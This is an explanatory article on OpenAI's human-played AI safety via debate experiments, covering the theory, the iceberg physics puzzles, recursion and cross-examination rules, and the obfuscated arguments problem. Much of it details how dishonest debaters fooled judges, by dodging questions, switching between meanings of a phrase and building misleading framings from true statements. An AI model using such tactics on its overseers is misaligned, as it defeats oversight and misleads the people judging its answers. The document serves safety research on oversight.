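# How human debate experiments at OpenAI uncovered the obfuscated arguments problem

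## What debate was meant to do and why people stood in for machines

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training artificial intelligence on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue for rival answers, and a judge, who knows less than they do, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the proposal in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at the AI company OpenAI. In 2019 and 2020, a small team at the company tried it with people in all three roles. The team found a rule against one dishonest tactic after another, until it met one that no rule seemed to stop, which it called the obfuscated argument. This is an argument for a wrong answer whose few flaws neither debater can locate, though both know that the conclusion is false.

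### Feedback from people who cannot check the work

A machine-learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. For Go, a program can supply this signal by counting the score. For recognising images or driving, a person can supply it by showing the right behaviour or rating the system's attempts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed to other tasks for which nobody has a good signal, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these tasks or take in enough of the material to judge somebody else's attempt. The results of an economic policy do provide a signal, but they take years to appear.

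Developers therefore tend to reward something easier to measure, and a system that pursues that measure hard enough can stop serving the real aim. Christiano and his co-authors gave the example of a system rewarded according to users' satisfaction ratings, which might learn to keep up false appearances.

*Writeup*, the February 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI, illustrates the same difficulty with a layperson who hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look. A wrong answer that looks right earns as much as a correct one, and it may take less work. Human ratings would put an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics in the physicist's position, even if such ratings work well for weaker systems. The problem had already appeared on a small scale in an earlier OpenAI experiment, where an agent in a three-dimensional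 simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked like the right one in the flat video clip that the human evaluator watched.

### The 2018 debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei started from the idea that people can often recognise a flaw in an answer once someone points it out, even if they could not have found it themselves. The criticism may also be wrong, so someone must be able to criticise it in turn, and so on. A debate between two equally capable AI systems provides all these layers of criticism.

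In the simplest version, both players see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss and neither benefits from letting a false statement pass. The judge's instruction might be "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Neither player has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. The system would train by playing many such games against copies of itself, the self-play method that had produced superhuman players of Go and chess. After training, users would need only the opening answer, since the purpose of the debate is to make that answer honest.

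All this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They presented it as something to test, and expected it to hold in some settings and perhaps fail in others. Where it holds, a player who lies should lose to one who exposes the lie, and training should push both players towards the truth.

Their running example was where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing to add, Bob wins. She may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because abandoning her answer would concede that Bob's objection was good. The judge's opinion flips with almost every statement, so the game ends when a player no longer expects to change the judge's mind,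 rather than when the judge feels sure.

### One path through the tree

A full case for Bali would have to cover beaches, jet lag and the cost of the flight, none of which came up in the holiday debate, along with every objection and every reply. It would soon be too long for a judge to read. A full case like this forms an argument tree, in which a claim is supported by sub-claims, and those by further sub-claims, down to the leaves, which are claims with no further support. A debate follows a single path from the top of the tree to one leaf.

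A counting problem shows most clearly why examining one path might be enough. Irving and colleagues used the number of primes below some very large number, but the same method works on the numbers from 1 to 16, which contain six primes. If a dishonest player claims there are seven, the rules require that player to split the claim into two smaller claims whose counts add up to seven, and the challenger picks which one to examine next.

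| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | Actual number | Claimant's split | Challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge now has to decide only whether 15 is prime, and it isn't, because it is 3 times 5. Before this, the judge only had to check that each pair of numbers added up. When a total is false, at least one of the two halves it is split into must also be false, and the challenger picks a false half each time. If the claimant had said six and split the total truthfully, every choice the challenger could make would have led to a true leaf. Debate saves the judge more work on larger questions. For about a million numbers, the tree has about a million leaves, and the debate reaches one of them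 in twenty splits.

The judge can therefore treat one sound leaf as evidence for the whole tree if the challenger was aiming for the weakest point. A challenger who picked halves at random would have reached the number 15 only one time in sixteen. Irving and colleagues compared the judge to a beginner watching two professionals play Go. The beginner cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end. A single game is some evidence about which opening was better if the players are strong, but very little if they are weak.

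Debate grew out of iterated distillation and amplification (amplification for short), an older proposal that treats the same tree differently. Amplification answers a hard question by splitting it into sub-questions that a person, or a model trained to imitate one, can answer. Beth Barnes, a researcher on the OpenAI team, used the holiday question to explain it in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP. If you could hand sub-questions to copies of yourself, one copy might look up flight prices, another compare climates, and a third read the travel restrictions, and each could call on further copies. You would then put their answers together. In the primes example, amplification would check all sixteen numbers and add up the results, while the debate checked only one.

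Nobody has an unlimited supply of copies, so training builds the tree from the bottom. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrated the process with network security, where a person can judge whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The model first learns to imitate people on tasks of that size. A person then splits a slightly larger task into pieces, the model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The model trains on the combined answer until it can produce it in one step, and then it can help with still larger tasks. When Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of points, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting instead of a person, and they said the result did not show whether people can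 split up real problems.

The two methods differ in who answers the sub-questions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model with no stake in the final verdict answers each one. In debate, a player committed to one side answers them, and the opponent provides the protection against slanted answers. Debate has an advantage when good sub-questions are hard to think of, because its questioner is as capable as its answerer, whereas the questioner in ordinary amplification is a person or an imitation of one.

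### What the theory promised

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they demand, to estimate how far a debate could reach beyond its judge. They replaced the human judge with a program *H* that must finish in polynomial time: as the question *q* gets longer, the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its length. On its own, such a program can settle the problems in the class P. If one player may show it a piece of evidence *x*, it can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once somebody has found them. An opponent who may answer with *y* extends its reach again. The first player now wins only if some *x* holds up against every possible *y*, which in symbols is

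∃*x* ∀*y* : *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the front of the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. These problems include playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a deterministic physical process over exponentially many steps. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under whom optimal play gives the right answer.

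Optimal play in the prime-counting game requires the challenger to know the correct count for every range that the claimant might name. The proof therefore assumes that both players have unlimited computing power, and it also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and said future theory should relax both assumptions. The OpenAI team later raised the theoretical limit to a larger class, NEXP, but then had to lower it to a much smaller one, MA, for debaters with realistic computing power.

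Nobody on the team expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano wrote that they had hoped a trained model would represent a problem compactly, in a way that could replace an exponentially long argument. Debate would then let the model unpack only the parts the judge needed to see.

The ambitious goal behind this work was to learn anything that a model knows. More precisely, Barnes and Christiano wanted a training method that favors the right answer to a question whenever a model can efficiently find it, using a manageable number of human judgements and a reasonable amount of computation. They were concerned that a model might recommend a plan because it foresees a consequence that people would hate. If its overseers can find out what it foresees, they can reject the plan and train the model to stop making such plans. Barnes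 told Filan that this would be enough to catch deception, though she was less sure that it was necessary. It would not prevent accidents caused by ignorance, because a robot that walks off a cliff without knowing what a cliff is has no knowledge of the danger to reveal.

She also expected debate to work badly for rules of thumb that a model relies on because they worked across all of its training data. A judge could hardly confirm that they had worked without going through the data again. Debate suited knowledge that somebody can lay out as a chain of reasoning, with each step simple enough for a person to follow.

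### People in place of machines

The 2018 paper offered little evidence on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Its one machine experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and two players, one of whom had to argue for a wrong digit, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. That figure dropped to 74.4% if the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the liar commit to one digit. The players could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them, and nobody used language, which people use for most deception.

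A second game, with people as players, did use language. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge who could not see it. Each debater could reveal a single pixel. Irving and colleagues found in informal play that the honest side usually won. OpenAI had not tried this version with machine players, because it probably required natural language or common sense.

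In February 2019, Irving and Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* against waiting for AI systems to improve. Real debates in natural language were then far beyond any AI system, but the greatest uncertainty was about the human judge, whom researchers could study straight away. They proposed experiments in which people played both debaters and the judge. They suspected that debate would improve the answers of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen those of judges below it, and they saw no way to tell from theory which side of the threshold people are on.

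The experimenters wanted to know whether the winning strategy in a debate is honest. That is harder to establish than whether honest debaters usually win, because they could win under any set of rules if the liars were unskilled. A useful task also has to meet several competing conditions. The experimenters must know the right answer, yet a wrong answer has to seem plausible to the judge. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must still be able to check a few facts. The complete argument should be too long to fit into the debate, since otherwise the honest side can write out a proof. Hesitation must not reveal which debater is lying.

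Debates between experts before a lay judge came close to meeting these conditions, and Irving and Askell had tried a few on questions from theoretical computer science. In the first, even the layperson who was present throughout sided with the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who could not tell what the judge was thinking, never corrected the mistake. In the second, they let a judge ask questions during the debate. Their main lesson was that the structure of a debate matters a great deal.

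In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI made up mainly of Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving took up this work. They had experts play the AI systems and laypeople play the overseers. The team reasoned that a layperson facing a physicist is in much the same position as any human facing a machine that knows more than people do. Debate was also easier to act out than amplification. Barnes told Filan that an amplification tree of thirty questions would require thirty people who had not seen one another's work, while a debate over the same tree takes three.

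The team would learn more if debate failed with people than if it succeeded. Barnes and colleagues wrote that if a layperson cannot get honest answers out of human experts, the same method will probably struggle with machines of superhuman expertise. If the method did work on people, they would still be unsure whether it would work with debaters more skilled than any human. Irving and Askell had also warned that experts in most fields have practice only in trying to tell the truth, so physicists and computer scientists were not obvious choices for the dishonest debater.

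## Free-text debates over physics puzzles, 2019

The OpenAI team, called "Reflection-Humans", hired contractors to take part in the debates. From July to September 2019 it tried different subjects, groups of judges and ways of measuring success. The debates had very few rules at this stage. An honest debater defended the correct answer to a question, and a dishonest debater defended a clearly worse one. They took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters, or about sixty words, and there was no rule for which point they had to settle.

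### Two baselines, then a target

The team first planned to collect many verdicts from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers would read transcripts of finished debates and pick the better answer, and the team would compare their accuracy with two baselines. In the baseline that was easier to beat, judges read only the question. In the harder one, they also read a single explanation, which argued for either the correct answer or an incorrect one. A judge who believes every explanation will be right exactly as often as the explanations are. If judges did no better after a debate, the opponent's criticism would not be helping them tell a good explanation from a bad one.

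The workers tried to finish their tasks as fast as possible, and Barnes and colleagues worried that even screening for smart workers would not produce good data. They also thought judges might need to interact with the debaters. They switched to very able, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

Inattention could hardly explain these bad verdicts, though it could have explained those from hurried workers. Barnes told Filan that even a judge with perfect reading comprehension might not be able to solve the problem. She asked him to imagine listening to two physicists discuss something he did not understand at all, each claiming that the other's argument contained a flaw. He could follow every word and still not know which alleged flaw to investigate. The debaters know which flaw is real, but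 a free-text debate gives the judge no way to use their knowledge.

Barnes and colleagues therefore stopped asking whether debate was better than nothing. If honesty had the same built-in advantage in practice as in theory, that advantage should be large and easy to see. They set a target that judges should identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They added a less formal condition, that experimenters and participants should feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage.

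A high target also saved time. Telling an accuracy of 60% from one of 50% takes roughly two hundred verdicts, even if the baseline is known exactly. But if honest debaters won 90% of debates, they would lose four or more out of ten in only about one of every eighty sets of ten. So a few losses in ten debates were enough to show that a set of rules had missed the target, and the team could change the rules and start again.

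Barnes still preferred this approach in June 2025, when she commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which proposes a newer form of debate. She argued that an experiment designed to detect a small improvement over a baseline needs many debates, so each has to be cheap and shallow. She preferred to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with the material, and to demand very high reliability. Irving replied that this standard had set her experiments apart from some of the later ones.

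Working this way leaves outsiders little to check. Barnes and colleagues described how the free-text debates failed but reported no win rates. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for what she had been doing.

### Choosing the questions

The team tried several kinds of question before settling on physics. In one, the debaters could read a whole text, but the judge saw only a limited number of quotations from it. The judge lacked information but might understand all the ideas involved. Physics puzzles were harder because the judge had to follow arguments that used unfamiliar and confusing concepts, a difficulty that Barnes and colleagues thought debate would have to handle.

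The team took its puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book by L. C. Epstein. The questions are short and tricky, range from mechanics to relativity, and require a careful grasp of concepts more than calculation. When the team advertised for skilled dishonest debaters in August 2020, Barnes wrote in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* that the problem set consisted mostly of a few of the harder questions from the book's early sections, along with some probability and statistics puzzles.

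Barnes and colleagues listed six properties of an ideal question:

- Smart, attentive judges often get it wrong on their own, while the debaters reliably get it right. Without this gap, nobody could tell whether the debate had helped.
- The experimenters can understand it fairly well, so that they can follow which claims are false and how the parts of each argument fit together.
- It has no simple, knock-down argument for the correct answer. The team was interested in problems where several strands of reasoning have to come together.
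- It needs little formal mathematics. The team was fairly confident that debate would work there and wanted to study fuzzier reasoning.
- The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and do not rely only on having observed what happens.
- Anyone who understands the problem will agree that one answer is right.

Some of these requirements are hard to meet together. A question that smart judges get wrong may also be too hard for the experimenters, although they can read the answer in the book and discuss it for as long as they like.

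A question about a slinky, the toy made from a loose coil of spring, did not meet the requirement of understanding. Videos show beyond doubt that slinkies behave in counterintuitive ways, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation for it. The honest debater could have offered only the observation, which does not break down into smaller steps that an opponent can challenge. The team did not expect or require debate to work in such cases.

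Several other questions had no single right answer. The team often discovered this while constructing the dishonest side's case, when a supposedly bad argument turned out to be a reasonable reading of an underspecified question. They could often fix such a question by changing the set-up. The team was looking for "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", because it is easier to see what went wrong when the question is easy.

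### The ice and the air bubble

In one of the team's examples, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level go down, stay the same or rise?

The water level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water. Suppose the ice weighs 9 kilograms. While it floats, it displaces 9 kilograms of water, which is 9 litres. When it melts, it becomes 9 litres of water and exactly fills the space it had taken up below the surface.

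A 3-litre bubble makes the block bigger but adds almost nothing to its weight. The block's volume rises from 10 litres to 13, and it floats higher, with 4 litres above the surface instead of 1. It still displaces 9 litres of water and melts into 9 litres.

Epstein's version of the puzzle has three icebergs, each in a bath full to the brim. One iceberg contains an air bubble, one a pocket of unfrozen water and one an iron railway spike. The volumes below assume 9 kilograms of ice in each iceberg and convenient sizes for the contents.

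| Inside the ice | Water displaced while floating | Space taken up after melting | Water level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 litres of air | 9 litres | 9 litres | Unchanged |
| 1 kg of unfrozen water | 10 litres | 10 litres | Unchanged |
| Iron spike of 0.8 kg, about 0.1 litres | 9.8 litres | 9.1 litres | Falls |

The spike matters because it ends up on the bottom of the bath. While the ice carries the spike, the berg displaces enough extra water to support the spike's weight. Once the spike sinks, it displaces only its own small volume.

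The reasoning takes only a few lines, yet it still confuses people who know some physics. In the Physics Forums thread *Icebergs in Baths*, a reader of Epstein's book with the username neorich accepted its answers for the unfrozen water and the spike but not for the air bubble. According to the book, moving the bubble to the top of the iceberg would change neither the iceberg's weight nor its displacement, and popping the bubble would then leave an ordinary iceberg. neorich found this reasonable, but an argument that the water level must fall also seemed reasonable. In that argument, air has weight, so the floating iceberg must displace a little extra water to support it. When the ice melts, the air escapes and the bath gets back only the weight of the ice.

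The mistake is hard to spot because the air does have weight, about 3.6 grams for the 3 litres in the example. But the bubble also leaves 3 more litres of the berg above the water. Air, like water, holds objects up by the weight of what they displace, which for 3 litres is again about 3.6 grams, so the two effects cancel. Other forum members explained that the bubble has no effect as long as the air inside is as dense as the air outside, and that neorich would be right about a bubble of highly compressed air. One participant was at first puzzled by the spike instead, and halfway through writing the message saw why the level falls.

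neorich had the correct answer, a sound argument for it and people willing to help, and nobody in that discussion was trying to mislead anyone. Even so, neorich needed several messages to see what was wrong with the rival argument. A judge in one of OpenAI's debates did not know which answer was correct, and one of the two debaters had the job of making the wrong answer convincing.

### How dishonest debaters avoided the point

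Unlike the prime-counting game, the free-text debates had no rules to stop a dishonest debater from evading a challenge. If an honest debater found the flaw in an argument and asked about it, the dishonest debater could write about something else.

One exchange about the icebergs shows how this worked. Just after the two sides had agreed on a point, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after melting if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. It would, because the ice still displaces its own weight of water. But admitting this would have been awkward for the dishonest side. A hollow iceberg is much like one whose density varies a great deal, so anyone who accepts that uneven density makes no difference will struggle to explain why a bubble should. Answering no would have meant defending a false claim about ice without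 a bubble.

The dishonest debater gave neither answer, asking instead what it meant for the density to vary and whether the overall density was supposed to stay constant. The debater then asked the honest debater to explain why two bergs called A and W, presumably those containing air and water, had the same answer despite their different densities. Barnes and colleagues wrote that the dishonest debater was pretending not to understand in order to stall, and had added the new question to try to gain control of the debate.

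A reply like this can look careful to a judge who does not know the physics. The request for clarification sounds precise, but the answer for floating ice is the same whether or not the overall density changes. The honest debater can answer the new question by explaining that density affects how high an iceberg floats, while the water it displaces depends on its weight. But this explanation uses up much of the debater's next sixty words and leaves the original question unanswered. If the honest debater instead insists on an answer to the original question, both sides appear to be avoiding a question.

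Dishonest debaters also ignored questions or said they were too poorly specified to answer. Barnes told Filan that they might respond to a criticism by claiming to find a problem in the other side's argument, or by pretending that the critic had been talking about something else. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections had been answered. Many debates never narrowed down, and the two sides kept repeating slightly different versions of their most persuasive points.

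This removed much of the protection that debate was supposed to provide. Lying is difficult when an opponent can force close examination of any claim, because every claim in the liar's case must still look true up close. But a liar who can always change the subject may get away with even an obviously false claim.

Another dishonest tactic was to break the problem down in the wrong way and then make a series of statements that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. neorich's honest mistake was similar. It is true that air has weight, that a floating berg has to support everything inside it, and that the air escapes when the ice melts. Someone who solves the puzzle by adding up these weights will conclude that the water level falls. Checking the statements one at a time will not reveal the error, because the framework leaves out the fact that the surrounding air also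 helps to hold up the berg.

Barnes and colleagues noticed that honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack a compelling case from the dishonest debater than when they presented their own case and the dishonest debater had to attack it. In the first situation, the honest debater has to persuade the judge to abandon a way of thinking that already seems to make sense, and to do so in short messages while the dishonest debater keeps adding true statements.

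### Changing the rules

Skilled liars won these debates, as they often do when people debate. Barnes told Filan that she had once found the whole idea of debate unpromising, given how dismal political debate is. She later decided this was weak evidence, because as far as she could see people had never tried very hard to design forms of debate that favour the truth. On that view, an honest debater's loss showed a fault in a particular set of rules, and the team could look for better ones.

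By the last quarter of 2019, the team had settled on a procedure for testing and revising the debate rules. It ran debates to see whether the current rules worked. When the rules failed, it tried to state the problem as precisely as possible, with practical examples, a theoretical description or both. It then designed a rule to address that problem, checked that the rule did not create an obvious new one, worked out how people could debate under it, and ran more debates. If the rules seemed to work, the team would try harder to find weaknesses in them by running more debates, asking harder questions, assigning people inside and outside OpenAI to look for flaws, or offering a cash reward for finding them.

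The team did most of this testing itself instead of recruiting outside judges and debaters, because the rules still had many faults that were easy to find and a large trial would only have confirmed them slowly. But the team members had written the rules and knew the questions well, so they were not typical judges. They could tell from their own impressions that a dishonest tactic worked, but those impressions were only weak evidence that no such tactic remained.

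Barnes and colleagues defined success and failure in advance. They would succeed if they found a form of debate that worked reliably on the hardest questions and against the most devious dishonest strategies they could find. Failure would ideally be a clearly stated problem that made debate impossible for at least some kinds of question, but a single question and a dishonest strategy that reliably won on it would also count. Barnes told Filan that she hoped for arguments that a rule excluded a whole class of dishonest strategies, including ones no human debater had thought of, rather than just people trying and failing to break the rules.

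The debater who supplied the framework had an advantage, which suggested that both sides should have the same opportunities. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had raised a related concern based on Policy Debate, a form of competitive debating in which attacking a case and building one are known to be unequal tasks. The team also worried that the first or last speaker might have an advantage. It therefore wanted the debaters to move at the same time, and each to present a positive case and have a chance to attack the other's.

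Simultaneous moves would not stop debaters from dodging questions, so the team considered using formal styles of argument, making debaters commit to claims in advance, and devoting each new round to a single claim from the previous one. All of these required the dishonest debater to stand by a specific claim, but the debaters soon found that even "the iceberg" could mean the ice with or without the air inside it.

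## Zooming in on one claim, and cross-examination, late 2019

To stop dishonest debaters from changing the subject, the OpenAI team made each round of a debate narrower than the last. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues published in February 2020, each new round is only about one disputed point from the round before. The team called this recursion. After a few rounds, the dispute should be small enough for a layperson to settle, and whoever wins it wins the debate. A dishonest debater gains nothing by returning to the most persuasive part of the case, because the judge is no longer deciding that part.

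### The rules of a round

In each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round then goes as follows:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four supporting claims. Together with the main claim or objection, these may take up at most 250 characters, or about forty words.
2. Both debaters write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters in total. An objection can target one supporting claim or the way the claims fit together.
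3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection from the other side. A debater who concedes an objection adds it to their own argument. A debater who challenges one is willing to let the whole debate depend on it.
4. If there are challenged objections and the debate has not reached its depth limit, which caps the number of rounds, one of these objections becomes the subject of a new round.
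5. If there are none, or the debate has reached the limit, the judge decides.

The judge receives the text of every round but uses the earlier rounds only as context for judging the last one. In that round, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than without it.

The team had not settled how to choose among several challenged objections, so for the time being it let the dishonest debater choose. If honest debaters could win even then, they should also win under a fairer method. Choosing was also a smaller advantage than it might seem, because an honest debater who challenges only bad objections and raises only good ones will be right about whichever objection the dishonest debater picks. In 2020, the team began to deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing.

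Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A judge can then accept anything both sides agree on, and should rule against a debater if there is compelling evidence that the debater lied even once. Looking for a lie can be much easier than weighing two long arguments about unfamiliar physics.

The assumption will often be false, especially early in training, when both machine debaters may lie. Barnes and colleagues argued that honesty is still the best strategy if judges prefer an honest debater to every kind of dishonest one more than half the time, no matter how they judge two liars. But the researchers worried that a model might never learn this strategy if telling fewer lies brought no reward until it stopped lying altogether. A reader replied in the comments that judges would tend to catch the more blatant of two liars first, which would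 reward small improvements. The reader added that this depended on how strictly judges punished false statements about side issues.

### Nine primes up to 20

The write-up illustrates the rules with a debate over how many primes there are up to 20. The correct answer is eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19), but the dishonest debater claims nine.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
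|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

To support the first claim, the dishonest debater needs smaller counts that add up to nine, such as five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second count is correct, so the honest debater objects to the first count, which becomes the subject of round two. The dishonest debater must now defend a count of five primes up to 10, when there are only four. They could claim three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

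The trick is that "between" is ambiguous. If the range includes 5, it contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the total counts 5 twice. If the range starts after 5, the addition is sound, but the range contains only one prime, 7. The dishonest debater therefore wants to leave "between" undefined for as long as possible, so that it can include 5 when the honest debater attacks the count and exclude 5 when the honest debater attacks the addition.

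In the write-up's example, the honest debater asks what "between" means before choosing an objection. The other debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater then attacks the count and quotes this answer to the judge, who only needs to check the numbers from 6 to 10 for primes. If the answer had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

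### A claim with two meanings

In the physics debates, the ambiguous terms were much harder to define than "between". The dishonest debater's arguments often had a simple form:

- *X* is true.
- *X* implies *Y*.
- Therefore *Y* is true.

Suppose *X* has two reasonable meanings, one that is true but does not imply *Y*, and another that implies *Y* but is false. If the honest debater attacks *X*, the dishonest debater claims to have meant the true version. If the honest debater attacks the step from *X* to *Y*, the dishonest debater claims to have meant the version that implies *Y*. Barnes and colleagues compared this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

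Recursion made the tactic more useful because each new round took a small claim out of the surrounding argument, which may have been the only sign of what the claim meant. The debaters also had very little space to explain themselves.

The team encountered the problem in a debate about the iceberg with an air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases (*X*), and so the water spills over (*Y*).

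In the earlier example, 9 kilograms of ice surround a 3-litre bubble. If the whole bubble lies below the waterline, the iceberg displaces 9 litres of water, 6 of them with ice and 3 with air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 9 litres of it are under water.

| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before the air escapes | After | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water rise? |
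|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water displaced by the ice alone | 6 litres | 9 litres | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Water displaced by the ice and any air inside it | 9 litres | 9 litres | No | Yes |

The ice displaces 3 more litres than before, but the air displaces 3 fewer, so the water level stays the same. The dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean only the ice if the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, and go back to including the air if the honest debater denied that the water would spill over.

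The phrase had other possible meanings too. "Displacement" could include the air the iceberg pushes aside above the water. "Weight" could mean the iceberg's mass times gravity or the slightly smaller force with which it presses down in air. Whether a statement about displacement was correct could depend on any of these differences.

Judges could not simply rule against debaters who used ambiguous phrases, because honest debaters had to use them too. The honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge. Barnes and colleagues drafted such an explanation, which said the other side had first relied on an increase in all the displaced water and was now defending only an increase due to the ice. It took about 220 of the 250 characters allowed, and they found that explanations like this did not work reliably. They expected the problem to get much worse in subjects less familiar than volume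 and displacement.

If a phrase has only two meanings, the honest debater can ask which one applies and then choose what to attack. But a more complicated concept may have so many meanings that no explanation short enough for the judge can narrow them down to one. The dishonest debater can then clarify the phrase and still have at least two meanings to switch between.

### Questioning an earlier copy

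Switching meanings works because the dishonest debater knows which part of the argument is under attack before having to say what a phrase means. The team's solution was cross-examination, which lets the opponent later question a copy of the debater as they were just after writing the statement, before knowing which part of the argument would be attacked. The team credited the idea to a conversation with Chelsea Voss.

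Under the February 2020 rules, a debater can cross-examine instead of making an argument. The debater chooses an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question of up to 200 characters. The copy replies within the same limit. The debater can ask several fresh copies, perhaps ten, which cannot communicate with one another, and choose which reply to show the judge. This happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the exchange the debater quotes. A diagram in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) shows a debater called Bob questioning Alice as she was two moves earlier.

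The dishonest debater now has two bad options. If the copies all give the same meaning, the dishonest debater is in effect committed to it, and the honest debater can attack whichever part of the argument is false under that meaning. If the copies give different meanings, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. When each copy is equally likely to choose either of two meanings, ten copies will all agree only about once in five hundred attempts.

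Barnes and colleagues illustrated this with the iceberg debate. The honest debater asks a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice.

If the copies usually reply that the phrase means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. The water spills only if the total displacement increases, and an increase for the ice alone does not establish that. The dishonest debater can no longer say that the phrase included the air, because the honest debater can quote the copies' reply.

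If they usually reply that "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the earlier claim that the iceberg sinks lower when the air escapes. By that definition, the air is part of the iceberg, and it escapes instead of sinking lower in the water.

The copies may also refuse to answer or insist that neither meaning is right. The honest debater can then rephrase the question to address their complaint and, if they still avoid it, quote the evasive reply to the judge. Barnes and colleagues were less sure of this case and only hoped the approach would work. They reasoned that a debater who never says anything specific cannot build an argument. If a copy will not say whether a claim is true, the dishonest debater should not be able to rely on that claim later, because the honest debater can quote the earlier refusal. Barnes and colleagues still thought that some mixture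 of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule.

Cross-examination also helped with the older problem of debaters ignoring questions. A debater could make an opponent take a position at any point and, before the main debate began, could collect claims that both sides accepted. Barnes told Filan that questioning saved copies was one of the things that made the team's form of debate feel much more promising, because it forces a debater to stay consistent.

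The rule could also work against honest debaters, who sometimes use a word in different senses. One reader of the write-up asked about this and suggested that the surrounding text would usually make the intended sense clear. Honest debaters can also make mistakes. If an honest copy gave a careless answer one time in twenty, an opponent who asked ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one careless answer to show the judge.

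Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and had looked promising in several examples. The iceberg example explains why the rule should work, but they gave no win rates with and without it, so it is unclear how often it helped.

### Two substitutes for copying a person

Machine debaters are easy to copy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) points out that a language model can serve as an independent copy if the earlier messages of the debate are removed from its input. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same technique as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate and asking it whether some statement is true.

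Nobody can do this to a person, because by the time the honest debater asks what "the iceberg" meant in the first round, the dishonest debater has anticipated the attack. The team therefore designed two games to give people similar incentives.

The first was good-faith backtracking. Suppose the honest debater takes "the iceberg" to mean only the ice and so attacks the step from displacement to spilling, but the dishonest debater then says that the phrase included the air. The honest debater did not expect this, so the two go back to the round where the phrase appeared. The dishonest debater confirms that it includes the air, and they replay the debate from there, with the honest debater free to attack a different claim.

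If the debaters got through a debate without going back, each had predicted every answer they wanted to use. Barnes and colleagues considered this equivalent to committing to the answers in advance. But a debater who expected to lose could keep sending the debate back and never let it finish, and in principle the game could last exponentially long. The debaters also had to share their thinking so that neither was constantly surprised. The team accepted relying on their good faith because it was testing whether the rule would work for machines, which would not need this substitute.

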